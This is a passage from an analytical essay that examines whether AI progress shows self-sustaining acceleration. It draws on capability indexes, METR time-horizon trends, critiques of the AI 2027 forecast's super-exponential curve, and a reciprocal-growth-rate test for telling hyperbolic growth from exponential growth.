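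Other authors have obtained very different dates from such lists. Gerald Hawkins used five "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thought, and his series converges on 2053. D. J. LePoire studied the progress of physics and found an S-shaped curve with its midpoint in 1925, which would mean that the fastest progress was already over. Kurzweil's records of computing prices are more reliable because they don't depend on which events a historian finds important. But cheaper computing is an input to AI research, so these records don't show how strongly AI contributes to its own improvement.

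### One bend in the AI record

AI has a much shorter record. One simple measure of algorithmic progress is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut this time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months on average. Since this calculation uses only the two ends of the period, it can't show whether progress was steadily exponential or started slowly and sped up.

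The Epoch Capabilities Index provides more points. Here are four models that held the highest score:

| Model | Date | Score | Average gain per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last column seems to show continuous acceleration partly because of which models were chosen. Epoch AI fitted the best scores over time and found a single change of pace, around April 2024. After that, scores rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before. A later fit, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. On this evidence, progress sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

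A steady gain in points is exponential growth when measured in training computation, a more practical unit. If doubling training computation adds about 4.5 points, then gaining 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation each year. Laboratories were rapidly adding staff and chips throughout this period, so the straight line is weak evidence of what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

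Anthropic has a criterion for distinguishing progress that AI itself speeds up from progress that is merely faster. The pace of progress must double, the doubling must be attributable to AI, and it must be sustained. On the index, that would mean moving from about 15 points a year to about 30. The acceleration has to last because the extra gain after six months would be only 7.5 points, about the difference between o1 and GPT-5, and one unusually good model could produce that by chance.

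Identifying the cause of a speedup is just as important. The pace almost doubled in 2024 and has stayed faster for more than two years. But the change coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering, at a time when AI did little of the research. A rule based only on the slope could have led observers to mistake a new training method for recursive self-improvement.

Even a real twofold acceleration wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because AI might have raised only the constant k in the growth law and left p unchanged.

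### A ruler that is too short

METR's time horizons have grown faster in recent years. In its figures from January 2026, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

These periods overlap, and the shortest one includes the fewest models. The figures are good evidence that growth since 2024 has been faster than the average since 2019, but weaker evidence that the doubling time is still falling. A single drop from seven months to four would also make the average doubling time shorter for later starting dates.

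METR's tests may no longer be able to settle the matter. Its time horizon estimates for recent models rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and then to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos Preview result is a lower limit, and the true horizon could be slightly or many times longer.

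Modelling choices also affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent. At a four-month doubling time, a 20 percent reduction is equivalent to moving a model's release by more than five weeks. This hardly affects a trend over several years, but it can matter a great deal when judging whether the latest doubling took three months or four.

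Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), using data from the laboratories. On his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. These tasks are a useful check on general benchmarks because the feedback loop needs AI that can do research. AI could still be contributing, since a laboratory could get more research done by running the same abilities more cheaply or on more projects. But anyone who claims that AI research ability is already exploding has to explain why the growth doesn't appear in results on such closely related tasks.

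### The curve behind AI 2027

The forecast that accompanied AI 2027 used the time horizon to predict future progress. It gave some probability to ordinary exponential growth and some to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The super-exponential version corresponds to a p of about 1.15, and its doubling times add up to ten times the first one.

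Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes:

| Months from now | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 64 | about 415 |
| 36 | 512 | about 3.8 million |
| 40 | 1,024 | no finite value |

After a year, the two curves are close enough that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After two years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 1,000 hours (half a year of full-time work) on the exponential and more than 6,600 hours (over three years) on the other curve. Testers would need tasks that long, and human performance on them to compare with the AI's.

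In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the forecast's super-exponential curve had too little support in the data. Another objection was that the starting horizon had surprisingly little effect on the date. A simplified version of the calculation shows why.

Suppose the forecast requires a horizon ten doublings longer than today's. With the shrinking doubling times, this takes 26 months. If today's horizon were a billion times shorter, the system would need about 30 more doublings, but they would add only 13 months. On an exponential curve with a constant four-month doubling time, those doublings would add ten years. The curve's finite endpoint largely determines the forecast, so what AI can do today hardly affects it.

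A forecaster could reasonably answer that the four months and the 10 percent describe progress from a particular starting point, and that a system with a horizon a billion times shorter would need different values. But that makes the choice of values more important. The forecaster then needs evidence that doubling times should start shrinking at the present horizon, and by about 10 percent each time.

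Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but he kept the super-exponential possibility. One reason was that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins, and a forecast for the next few years depends mostly on that timing.

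The AI Futures Model, a later model from the same team, represents the automation of coding and research in more detail and lets users adjust how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. The shape of the horizon curve still has a large effect. In this model, switching from slightly super-exponential to exponential growth delays superintelligence by more than a decade. The added detail makes this assumption easier to inspect, but the available horizon data are not enough to show which setting is correct.

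### When rising percentages lead to infinity

A growth rate can keep rising without producing a finite-time singularity, although the early growth can look like the start of one. In Forethought's example of monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent, the level rises as e^(0.05·t²), with t in months, so the nth doubling finishes after about 3.7·√n months. The first doubling takes 3.7 months and the second only 1.5, but the hundredth isn't complete until month 37 and the ten-thousandth until month 372. A finite-time singularity would require infinitely many doublings by a fixed date, and here only finitely many are complete by any date.

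Compare this with a hyperbola whose growth rate is 0.6/(7 − t):

| Month | Forethought's example | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 70% | no finite value |

The hyperbola has a lower growth rate than the other measure from month 2 to month 5, yet only the hyperbola reaches infinity. An observer who stopped in month 4 would probably have worried more about the other measure.

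Dividing 1 by each month's growth rate distinguishes the two. For the hyperbola, the result is 10 in the first month, then 8.3, 6.7, 5, 3.3 and 1.7. It falls by the same amount each month and reaches zero in month 7. In Forethought's example, the result is 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and 1.7. It falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

This works for every exponent in the growth law. If the percentage growth rate is g = k·A^(p − 1), then

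dg/dt = (p − 1)·g², so d(1/g)/dt = −(p − 1)

The reciprocal falls in a straight line when p is above 1, stays constant when p is 1, and rises when p is below 1. It also gives p directly, so no one has to choose the date of the infinity first.

If world population followed a curve with p close to 2, the reciprocal of its growth rate would fall by about one year every year. In 1963, when the growth rate was 2.28 percent, the reciprocal was about 44 years, which implied that population would become infinite around 2007. By 2026 the growth rate had fallen to 0.83 percent and the reciprocal had risen to about 120 years. The reciprocal had been rising since the 1960s, even though the population totals looked consistent with the doomsday equation until the 1990s.

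For AI, the test is harder to use because growth rates are noisier than levels. Forethought warns that behaviour near the boundary between types of growth depends on very small differences, while measurements of intelligence are rough. A straight line over a few years also can't establish what happens at levels no system has reached. Still, a reciprocal that fell steadily for several years would be stronger evidence for a hyperbola than a chart that curved upwards.

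### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Several processes could produce the AI record so far, and they differ in what should happen next:

| Explanation | What progress in algorithms should do |
|---|---|
| More staff and chips, with little feedback | Slow down when investment stops growing |
| A constant speed-up from AI | Rise to a faster pace once, then keep that pace if inputs keep growing as before |
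| A temporary growth spurt | Speed up, then slow as the parts that AI can't improve dominate |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Keep speeding up even with fixed staff and chips |

Separating them requires knowing how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much computation went into training models since 2024, so they can't tell how much of a new model's ability came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the computation figures.

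They also ask for research spending, broken down into staff, computation for experiments and computation for AI researchers. Total spending would also help if laboratories reported how the prices of these inputs had changed. Suppose a laboratory's research budget quadruples in a year while its algorithmic efficiency triples. If input prices rose by a third, research effort tripled and the returns to research (r) are 1. If prices fell by a quarter, effort rose more than fivefold and r is only about 0.66. No existing price index suits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

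Laboratories could also record what share of their technical advances came from AI. They should weight each advance by its size, since a hundred small code improvements may be worth less than one new training method. This record would help with the attribution that Anthropic's criterion requires, and it would show whether AI contributed to the whole process or only to the parts where a computer can check the result.

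Better tests of long tasks would extend METR's record past 16 hours, but the longer record would still mix the effects of AI, staff and chips. The most informative period might be one in which staff and chips grew more slowly, perhaps for lack of power or capital. If algorithmic progress slowed too, investment had probably been driving most of it. If progress kept accelerating with nearly constant staff and chips, that would be much better evidence of self-sustaining acceleration than anything in the current record.
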